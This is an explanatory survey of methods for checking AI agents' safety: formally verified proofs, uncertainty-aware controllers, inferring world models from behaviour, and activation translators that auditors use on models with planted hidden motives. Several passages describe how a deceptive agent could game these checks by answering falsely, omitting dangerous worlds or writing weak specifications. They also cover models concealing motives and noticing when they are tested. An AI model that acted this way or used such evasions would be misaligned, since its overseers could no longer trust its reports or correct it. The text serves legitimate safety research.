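Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches that work this way. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its environment.
- The safety specification describes which of those effects are acceptable.
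- The verifier provides evidence that other people can audit, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof that the system always meets the specification or an upper bound on the probability that it fails. The verifier can check the AI's outputs alone, so it doesn't matter how developers built the AI or whether anyone can interpret it. None of the three components needs access to the agent's internal states.

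A plan proved safe relative to the world model may still be unsafe in the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a plan is provably safe for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the plan is safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. For 1,000 steps and ε = 1/10,000, that is about 90%. Meeting RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 10,000 over the same 1,000 steps would require ε to be about 1 in 10 million. The value of ε also has to hold for the plans the agent proposes, and a search over plans may favor those the model gets wrong.

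One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, though the guarantee is then correspondingly weaker. They add that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate models must be possible. But the only accurate model might be inside that AI, and the vault's owner needs one from a source the AI doesn't control.

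People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. A plan for the vault would have to work against every burglar on the list. Nobody has to predict which burglar will come, but whoever writes the list still has to include that burglar.

### Who writes each part

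Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building the world model by how much safety each would provide. A trained black-box simulator, such as the SmartVault's predictor, ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited, even if AI helped write them, rank higher. Models that have been proved to be sound simplifications of physics rank higher still.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications in a similar way. One of the middle levels uses formal logic but relies on a neural network to connect human concepts with physical states. That network is a mapping φ, so a designer would have to test it like any other mapping. They also consider a rule that a chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful. They point out that checking this rule requires a reliable way to extract the AI's beliefs, which is the difficulty a separate model was meant to avoid.

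An agent can safely write some parts of such a system but not others:

| Part the agent writes | What can go wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| World model | It omits a way for the diamond to disappear | An audit by people who know the vault, or tests in the real vault |
| Specification | It describes something weaker than "the diamond is in the vault" | Someone who knows what the owner wants and can read the formal statement |
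| Proof | It contains an invalid step | The proof checker |
| Proof checker | It accepts invalid proofs | A second, independent checker |

Only in the case of the proof does a routine, automatic check catch the error.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof assistant such as Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs that a computer can check line by line. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have also verified, so it is very hard to get an invalid proof past it.

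Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a clear example. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems. To know that the theorem is true, a reader has to check only that the short statement at the end matches Fermat's, without reading the rest. Mathematicians had agreed on what the theorem states centuries before Claude existed.

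The statement needs checking as well as the proof. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) from the AI company OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. These files still passed because the checker tests only whether a proof establishes the statement in the file.

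A statement about diamonds would be much harder to check than Fermat's. Its meaning would depend on formal definitions of "diamond", "vault" and "inside", and an agent that wrote those definitions could make the statement easy to prove without changing its wording. This is the problem of choosing φ again, although here every definition is written down for a person to inspect.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

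Formal verification, or proving that a program has a certain property, used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

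The proofs start from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project looks for bugs by running small test programs that call a library's functions on huge numbers of inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these programs. Each proof shows that its program will exit normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 MB.

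Claude didn't have to decide what each library was for, because the OSS-Fuzz tests determined which functions to examine and which assertions had to hold, and "does not crash" means much the same for every program. The rest of the statement is the world model, which describes a computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux. Anyone who relies on the proofs needs to know who wrote that model and the definition of a crash, because a mistake in either could affect all 239 proofs.

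The guarantee doesn't cover larger inputs or functions that the tests never call. A library that unpacks compressed files could return the wrong contents without crashing and still pass, unless a test checked them. But this narrowness also makes the specification trustworthy. Not crashing is an easy condition to state, and the tests came from people who were looking for bugs.

Some errors can lie outside the proof. The kirancodes blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes running random inputs through a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The inputs exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof did not cover. In a verification project based on RISC-V, the Ethereum Foundation lists what readers still have to trust, including the specification of the processor, the tools that translate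 it and the program into Lean, the wording of the theorems, and any axioms. A safety criterion based on proof should come with a similar list, and the agent should not have written any of the things listed.

### When the agent also writes the specification

*Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested how well Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes specifications. It wrote arguably valid ones for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark called CLEVER. The benchmark's own check, which compares each specification with a reference version, also accepted the specification for 81.3%. Some of the specifications for the other 17.5% may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous task, but the only way to find out is to compare them with something the agent didn't write. Claude had no reason to cheat in this test, but an agent that did would look for a specification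 that seems valid and permits what it wants to do.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which an AI did all the work. An Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 translate some of the company's code into formal models, which led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they don't think it establishes that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. Similarly, a designer can safely use an agent's specification to find additional problems with a plan, but shouldn't approve a plan because it meets that specification.

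As proofs get easier to produce, writing specifications takes up more of the work, and developers have begun to automate it too. Galois' *FVSpec*, a benchmark funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, uses three AI agents to translate 11,039 tests from real Python projects into Lean. The original tests still define the intended behavior, but the agents have to infer the property each test expresses and may get it wrong. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes generators that produce specifications for a whole class of tasks, so that checking more programs takes no extra human effort. People then have to audit only the generator, but very carefully, because a flaw in it could appear in every specification it produces.

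### An impossibility result and what it leaves possible

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent able to run programs, whether it will ever run a dangerous one. Their proof uses an agent that runs some program p and, if p finishes, runs a dangerous program q. Predicting whether this agent will run q requires knowing whether p ever finishes, and no algorithm can determine that for all programs. If the agent has limited memory and running time, an algorithm can always answer the question, but it may take far too long.

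For any method of predicting safety, Franco and Gershenson also construct an agent that looks up the prediction about itself and does the opposite. If the method predicts that the agent is safe, the agent runs the dangerous program, and otherwise it behaves safely.

These results rule out a verifier that is right about every agent. But a verifier can reject everything it cannot prove safe, as Lean's checker rejects a true theorem that comes with a bad proof. It would reject the agent that does the opposite of the verifier's verdict. That agent would then behave safely, so the only loss would be the use of a harmless agent. The theorems don't address the main practical question of how many useful plans a cautious verifier would reject.

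Franco and Gershenson's result is harder to dismiss. They prove that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together, so a proof about the vault's AI would have to use a world model that includes any other agents that can reach the vault.

The successes of 2026 are in mathematics and software, where people can write down the relevant part of the world exactly. No comparable proof exists for anything like a diamond in a physical vault. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed research on AI agents up to the end of August. They found better evidence that agents had gained new ways to act than that anyone could independently verify the results. They want evidence from outside the model's account to establish whether an agent succeeded and complied with policy.

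### SafeCommit and the worlds nobody proposed

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) deals with agents that act on stored memories, which may be out of date or false. Its controller keeps a set of plausible worlds instead of a single world model. These worlds differ on safety-relevant facts that the evidence leaves open, and the controller lets the agent act only if the action is safe in all of them.

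In their example, a user asks an agent to delete temporary files and email a note saying it has finished. The agent remembers which folder is disposable and who should get the note. In one plausible world, both memories are correct. In another, the folder now holds shared results, so deleting it would do damage. In a third, an attacker planted the recipient's address. Deleting and sending are each unsafe in one of these worlds, so the controller permits neither. It first runs a simple check, called a probe, such as looking up who owns the folder.

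Let W be the set of worlds the controller has kept, and let Γ(ω) be the set of actions that are safe in world ω. An action a gets a certificate if

a ∈ Γ(ω) for every ω in W.

A certified action can be unsafe only if the true world is not in W. So if W contains the true world with probability at least 1 − α, the probability of an unsafe certified action is at most α.

To choose W, the controller scores each proposed world by how badly it fits the evidence, then keeps those with scores below a threshold. The threshold comes from earlier cases with a known true world. With 2,000 such cases and α = 5%, the threshold is the 1,901st lowest score among those true worlds.

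A world can get a score only if something proposes it. Let β be the probability that the true world is never proposed. Then

P(unsafe certified action) ≤ β + (1 − β)α ≤ α + β.

Calibration can reduce α but not β. A looser threshold keeps more of the proposed worlds, at most all of them, but it cannot add a world that was not proposed. More probes don't help either, because they only distinguish between proposed worlds.

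Akewar and Ranjan tested this in a simulator with three to six possible worlds per case. Acting on the best-fitting world was unsafe 41.2% of the time. With α = 5% and no missing worlds, SafeCommit reduced this to 2.6% and completed 97.4% of tasks. Without probes it was about as safe but completed only 44.7%, because it so often refused to act. The researchers then removed the true world from some of the lists:

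| True world missing | Unsafe actions | Upper bound, α + β |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| 5.0% | 6.2% | 10.0% |
| 10.1% | 10.1% | 15.1% |

The controller never declined to act in these runs. When the true world was missing, a dangerous action could look safe in every remaining world, so nothing seemed wrong. A rough calculation from the last row suggests that about three quarters of those cases ended in an unsafe action.

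The simulator removed worlds at random, but an agent that proposes the worlds might omit the one in which its plan fails. In that case β is a term the agent controls, and an estimate of β from ordinary cases gives little information about the cases that matter most. Akewar and Ranjan allow a language model to help propose worlds, though they restrict the final set with structured evidence and policy rules. They also want the safety map Γ to be independent of the model that proposes actions. The same reasoning supports having someone other than the agent propose the worlds. If a designer added a catch-all world in which nothing irreversible is safe, the agent could never do anything irreversible, because no probe could rule that world out.

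The certificate also applies to one decision at a time. If each of 20 actions had an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe action would be about 64%.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

If nobody else has an accurate model, the agent's may be the only one available. A designer could try to infer it from how the agent behaves, without reading the agent's internal states or asking it questions.

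*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible under certain conditions. The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. Goals can have several steps, up to a maximum depth n. The agent's failure rate must be at most δ, so for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

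The tester wants to know P, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and see which it pursues:

1. Ask the agent to go to s and take action a, and to repeat this for a fixed number of trials.
2. Let it succeed in either of two ways, by reaching s′ in at most r of the trials or by reaching s′ in more than r.
3. Observe from the agent's actions which of the two it pursues.
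4. Repeat with larger values of r until the agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r".

The best choice changes when r reaches the median number of times that s′ would occur. Suppose there are ten trials and P is 0.3. At r = 2, "more than 2" succeeds with probability 0.62, so a good agent chooses that. At r = 3, "at most 3" succeeds with probability 0.65, so the agent switches. The tester can conclude from the switch alone that P is between about 0.26 and 0.36.

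For agents with some failures, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P = 0.5, n = 201 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.05. For any δ below 1, the tester can make the error as small as they like if the agent can handle deep enough goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent that cares only about the next step need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

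A simplified version of the algorithm was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

This method doesn't require a mapping from activations to concepts, because the tester names the states. Richens and colleagues use the same algorithm for every agent, so the recovered model can't come from a probe fitted to a particular agent.

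But the theorem applies only when the agent can see the whole state of the environment, and the agent may not be able to see whether the diamond is in the vault. It must also interpret the goals as the tester does. If it takes "the diamond is in the vault" to mean "the camera shows a diamond", its choices will reveal what it expects the camera to show.

Rare events are also hard to infer from an agent's choices. If an action leads to a theft once in 10,000 times, an agent that knows this and one that thinks thefts never happen will make the same choices until a goal involves about 6,900 trials. Below that number, the most likely result for both is no thefts. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the recovered model to plan.

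### What behavior leaves undetermined

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can predict an agent in a new environment after watching it in a familiar one. They assume the agent is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the familiar environment. They also assume it chooses whatever its model predicts will work best.

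In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and it can be high or low for reasons the observer can't see. The AI is then used on patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. The two models below predict exactly the same results for the original patients, including how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome occurs:

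| Good outcomes | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, model A | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, model B | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model A would give the new patients treatment 1, and an AI with model B would give them treatment 0. Nothing in their behavior so far distinguishes the two.

Sometimes the observer can still rule out a decision. Let z be the value at which the drug fixes blood pressure, and let P<sub>d</sub>(z, good) be the share of original patients who had that value and a good outcome after treatment d. In the simple case where the AI knows nothing else about the patient, it is certain to prefer treatment 1 to treatment 0 when

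P<sub>1</sub>(z, good) − P<sub>0</sub>(z, good) − [1 − P<sub>0</sub>(z)] > 0.

The term in brackets is the share of patients for whom the observer has never seen what happens at z. In the example, the left side is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the AI might prefer either treatment. If 95% of patients already had blood pressure z, and the treatments worked for 80% and 40% of them, the left side would be 0.76 − 0.38 − 0.05 = 0.33. The observer could then be sure the AI would not choose treatment 0. Observed behavior is therefore a good guide to what the agent will do in situations like those it has often met, but not in the unusual cases a safety criterion is meant to catch.

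Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer cannot infer from behavior alone whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful. An observer therefore cannot check a criterion such as "the agent never does what it believes to be harmful" just by watching the agent.

This is consistent with the recovery theorem, which concerns new goals in an unchanged environment, because the second drug changes the environment. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can pursue every goal perfectly without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but it needs that knowledge to adapt when something interferes with one of them. The same gap could appear in the vault if a thief replaced the camera with a new model.

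### Whether an agent could spoil the recovery

An agent that recognizes the tester's questions and has something to hide can deliberately pursue the wrong goal. Suppose an action leads to a theft with probability 0.3, and the agent wants the tester to conclude that the probability is 0.2. In a series of 100 trials, it would have to switch from "more than r thefts" to "at most r thefts" at about r = 20 instead of r = 30. At r = 20, "at most r thefts" succeeds with probability less than 0.02, while "more than r thefts" succeeds with probability more than 0.98. The theorem still holds, but because the agent would almost always fail where it could easily succeed, δ is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

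The agent suffers this loss only if someone lets the trials run, so it loses nothing by answering falsely when the tester only records its choice. Once the trials run, the tester can count the thefts and no longer needs the agent's estimate. Recovering the estimate is most valuable for actions that are too dangerous to try, but for those the tester has no results to compare with the answers.

Checking the answers against each other catches only careless deception. The recovered probabilities for an action's outcomes should add up to 1, but an agent can meet this condition by answering as if some false model were true. Richens and colleagues describe a variant of their theorem which assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, which may be wrong. This variant recovers the agent's model instead of the true probabilities, so an agent that acted consistently on a false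 model during the test would appear to believe it.

The tester can discourage deception by mixing the questions with real tasks, so that the agent would have to do its work badly to give false answers. This is harder if the agent can tell when someone is testing it. As with any other check, developers should avoid training the agent on the verdicts.

A designer can still learn something from an agent that may be deceptive, because some of its answers are more trustworthy than others. If the recovered model predicts that a plan will end in a theft, the designer should reject the plan, since an agent that wanted to carry it out would have had a strong reason to hide the theft. If the recovered model predicts that the diamond will be safe, the designer should still require the plan to pass a check against a model the agent did not supply.

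## Translating a model's activations into words and checking the translation

An agent's choices can be consistent with more than one set of beliefs, and an agent with something to hide can choose in ways that mislead an observer. Developers with access to its activations can instead train a second network to translate them into words. In the vault example, an accurate translation would mention a theft even if the AI never did. But the judgment about whether the diamond is safe would then depend on another trained network, whose words may not mean what they seem to mean.

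Researchers have tested two kinds of translator. Natural language autoencoders write a free description of an activation, while activation oracles answer questions about it.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds a natural language autoencoder from three copies of the same language model. The target is the copy being studied, and its weights stay fixed. The verbalizer receives a single activation from the target, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs called an explanation. The reconstructor predicts the activation from the explanation alone.

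A verbalizer that has never received an activation as input writes nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be thinking about there. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's answer from the target's activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the answer. Claude saw the text but not the activation, so its answers were guesses, and they mostly summarized the text.

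The next stage doesn't use Claude's answers. Let h be an activation, z the explanation the verbalizer writes for it, and R(z) the vector the reconstructor produces from z. Both networks now learn to reduce the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²].

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards explanations that let the reconstructor copy the original activations more closely. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from ordinary text.

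The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²].

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and reconstructing every activation perfectly gives 1. If the mean squared error were 0.5 for guessing the average and 0.15 for the autoencoder, the FVE would be 0.7. The warm start typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training reached 0.6 to 0.8.

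### What the loss leaves open

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this loss does not require an explanation to be readable or to be related in meaning to the activation. The words affect the loss only through the reconstructor, which learns alongside the verbalizer. If the two learned to use "safe" whenever the target represented a theft and "stolen" whenever it represented a safe diamond, the copies would be just as good. The score alone would not reveal the switch, as with Putnam's "cat*".

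In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers began to write garbled text while the FVE went up. To look for private codes in the finished autoencoders, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The activations reconstructed from these altered explanations were only slightly worse, so the reconstructor relied little on exact wording or order. But these tests can't detect false statements, because rewording, reordering or translating a statement doesn't change whether it's true.

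### Editing an explanation to change behavior

A better test of what the words mean is to change them and see whether the target's behavior changes to match. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which it usually rhymed with "rabbit". The explanation for the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the target's activation. When the added vector was large enough, the target stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house".

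The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. The word "mouse" in the edited text might also have made the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had been planning.

Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the explanations of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and applied the resulting difference to the model's activations, it gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect. The edit contained no odd number to copy, so the result is stronger evidence that "reward" in these explanations had its ordinary meaning. However, the model's behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment didn't seem to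 work through Anthropic's public interface.

### Corroboration in the Opus 4.6 audit

During the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, researchers used explanations mainly to form hypotheses, which they checked by other means. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found such examples. This is good corroboration because the training data doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

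In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how internal features affect an output, supported this. The explanations also referred to deception, but only where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graphs are weaker evidence about intent than about the arithmetic.

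Nobody can look up whether a model believes it is being tested. The researchers therefore changed things that should affect this belief, for example by making test prompts more realistic, and found that mentions of testing in the explanations generally rose or fell as expected. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this belief in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

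These figures are useful for comparing tests but are not probabilities. The researchers flagged a transcript if any of 50 sampled explanations mentioned being tested. If each explanation independently had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, this rule would flag about 22% of transcripts, although the low rate in real conversations suggests that false alarms were much rarer.

The method can also miss what it is meant to detect. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the explanations showed suspicion of a test less often than the model's own writing did. Even explanations for words right next to a written suspicion didn't reflect it. A criterion that passes the vault's AI whenever no explanation mentions a theft would therefore be unsafe.

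### The auditing benchmark

The auditing benchmark uses a model organism, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training data included documents about an invented paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Developers then trained the variant to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. An AI auditor wins if it discovers that the variant knows it is exploiting errors in reward models.

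Auditors with a natural language autoencoder found the model's motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The autoencoder clearly helped, but auditors who had it still missed the motive in most cases.

Success also depended on which layer's activations the autoencoder translated. An autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the network produced text that mentioned reward models, while one for a layer two thirds of the way through did not. Earlier research had shown where to look in this variant, but an auditor of a new model wouldn't have that information.

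The explanations contained many false claims about the text the target had read. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighboring words were more reliable. Anthropic therefore advises reading explanations for themes and corroborating them independently. This is sensible for forming hypotheses, but a safety criterion usually depends on a detail. In the vault example, that detail is whether the diamond has been stolen, and the theme of a diamond in a guarded room is the same either way.

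### An autoencoder that started from false statements

A later experiment tested how much the explanations depend on the guesses used in the warm start. The experimenters trained several autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using Anthropic's code but 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. With ordinary guesses from Claude, the finished autoencoder had an FVE of 0.70, slightly below Anthropic's 0.75.

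In one of two controls on irrelevant content, the experimenters ended every guess with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer added this sentence to its explanations too. Reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 iterations. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information.

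In the other control, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, for example by comparing a list of retailers to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 iterations, 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage, and after 200, 0.6% did. By the end of training, 2 of 1,000 did, and neither showed any affection for it. Training can therefore remove content that doesn't help with reconstruction.

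For the main experiment, Claude had to identify the topic a model was probably processing and then write false statements related to it. For an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Not all of Claude's statements were false, and it almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly.

The experimenters had Claude Opus 4.8 judge each claim in the explanations of 1,000 new texts. They called a claim plausible if it was true of the text.

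| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false statements ended up explaining almost as much variance as the normal one (0.68 versus 0.70), although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The normal autoencoder's claims also became less truthful during training as its reconstructions improved. A developer who saw only the final scores would have had no reason to suspect that one of the autoencoders had started from false statements.

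The experimenters suggest two explanations. The first is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true details. The last paragraph of an explanation usually quotes the last word of the text. Removing this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affects it. An autoencoder whose warm start used only last paragraphs reached 0.67 after 540 iterations.

The second possibility is that the false claims follow a pattern the reconstructor can learn. If Claude tended to invent Portuguese villages for texts about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor could work out the real subject from the villages. The explanation would then inform the reconstructor but mislead a person. Both possibilities could be true.

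Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and the experimenters used little data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 gave more truthful explanations, with 64% of its claims about themes plausible, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. The judge also compared claims with the text rather than with the model's computation. A model could represent something false about the text, and the judge would then count a correct description of that representation as implausible.

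### Identifying an activation without describing it

False claims are also common in autoencoders for larger open models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four that Anthropic had released, for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations contradicted the text or had no support in it. Even so, another model given only the explanation could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

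When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders on three models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Anthropic had found that the rate of such claims stayed roughly constant for its own models, so the trend may depend on the model or on how researchers measure it. Neither result suggests that more training of the same kind would solve the problem.

Lek and colleagues also show that the loss ignores some useful information. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west with equal probability. An explanation that rules out north and south is informative, but the average of east and west is the same as the average of all four, so the explanation doesn't improve the best single guess. Their variant, Flow-NLA, rewards an explanation for narrowing down the possible activations. It reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72%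 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed individual claims in explanations from a released autoencoder and measured the effect on the copy. Changing the claim made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive, but the loss evidently depends little on whether most details are right.

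Dingeto also trained autoencoders in an artificial setting where every fact was known. All five standard runs developed private codes, in which the reconstructor depended on false wording. Dingeto exposed the codes by switching to a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's explanations. The share of coded claims that affected the copy fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect, so switching the reconstructor is a useful addition to paraphrasing. Dingeto also finds that explanations can be made to score well while containing false claims, so the score should never count as evidence of truth.

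The most relevant test for a safety criterion compares a true account with a false one that differs in a single claim. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to rank accounts. The reconstructor ranked the true account above accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the other account differed by one false claim, it ranked the true account higher only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. This test had 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, so the result could easily be luck. The false claims were also only about the conversation, which anyone could check. Claims about what a model intends matter more for safety and remain untested.

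Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that accurately rebuilding an activation from text shows only that the text contains enough information to identify that activation. Similarly, a library catalog number identifies a book without describing it.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle learns from questions with known answers, so its training rewards true statements, at least about the training examples. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) record a model's activations while it processes a text and feed them, with a question, to a copy of the model. The training questions concern the model's instructions, simple properties of the text (such as whether a review is positive), and the words just before or after the recorded activations. The researchers know the answers because they have the text. They used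 about a million examples.

They then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets, whose activations were not in the oracles' training data. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without naming it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that read activations. For models that followed a hidden, encoded instruction, it was right 59% of the time, against 52%. These results are promising for a tool that needed no task-specific adjustment, but 21% accuracy is far too low for a safety check.

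An oracle can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Activations contain a lot of information about the surrounding text, so the oracle may reconstruct the text and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. In the vault, such an oracle would behave much like a human simulator.

To test for text inversion, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave each model only a person's name. The name did not contain the answers to the questions put to the oracle, such as the person's favorite food. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of such questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions correctly, so the oracles recovered only part of the information the models had learned.

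In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) try to discourage text inversion during training. They split a model's written reasoning in two and have another model write a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This improved the oracles more than any of their other changes to the training method. The improved oracles still often gave made-up answers, and in many cases people could learn as much by reading the model's reasoning.

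### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the model it will inspect can make the oracle less effective. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained oracles on the activations of different copies.

An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time for models that gave hints and had no ordinary conversations mixed into their fine-tuning. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret named it 35% of the time. The differences were much smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret.

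Linear probes could still identify the word from the oracle's own activations, even though the oracle didn't name it. Removing the changes that training had made to some of the oracle's middle layers partly restored its ability to name the word. On a model hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" and "moon" oracles each tended to miss their own word.

The experiment used one small model and five words, so the effect may not generalize. The audited variant of Haiku 3.5 is a partial counterexample, since its autoencoder started as a copy of the variant and still revealed the motive in some runs. Even so, a developer who trains an oracle on a model that may already hide something should compare it with an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model.

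### When to believe an oracle's answer

Oracles usually give an answer even when they have little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. The experiments used four oracles and 20 secret words, so no method could be right more than 1 time in 20 without the activations.

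Asking the oracle for its confidence was useless. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time but was right only 22% of the time. In free text, it often wrote a generic word such as "secret" instead of naming one of the 20 candidate words. Having the oracle score each candidate worked much better. That oracle's accuracy rose to 59%, and the most confident half of the answers was at least 90% correct for every oracle.

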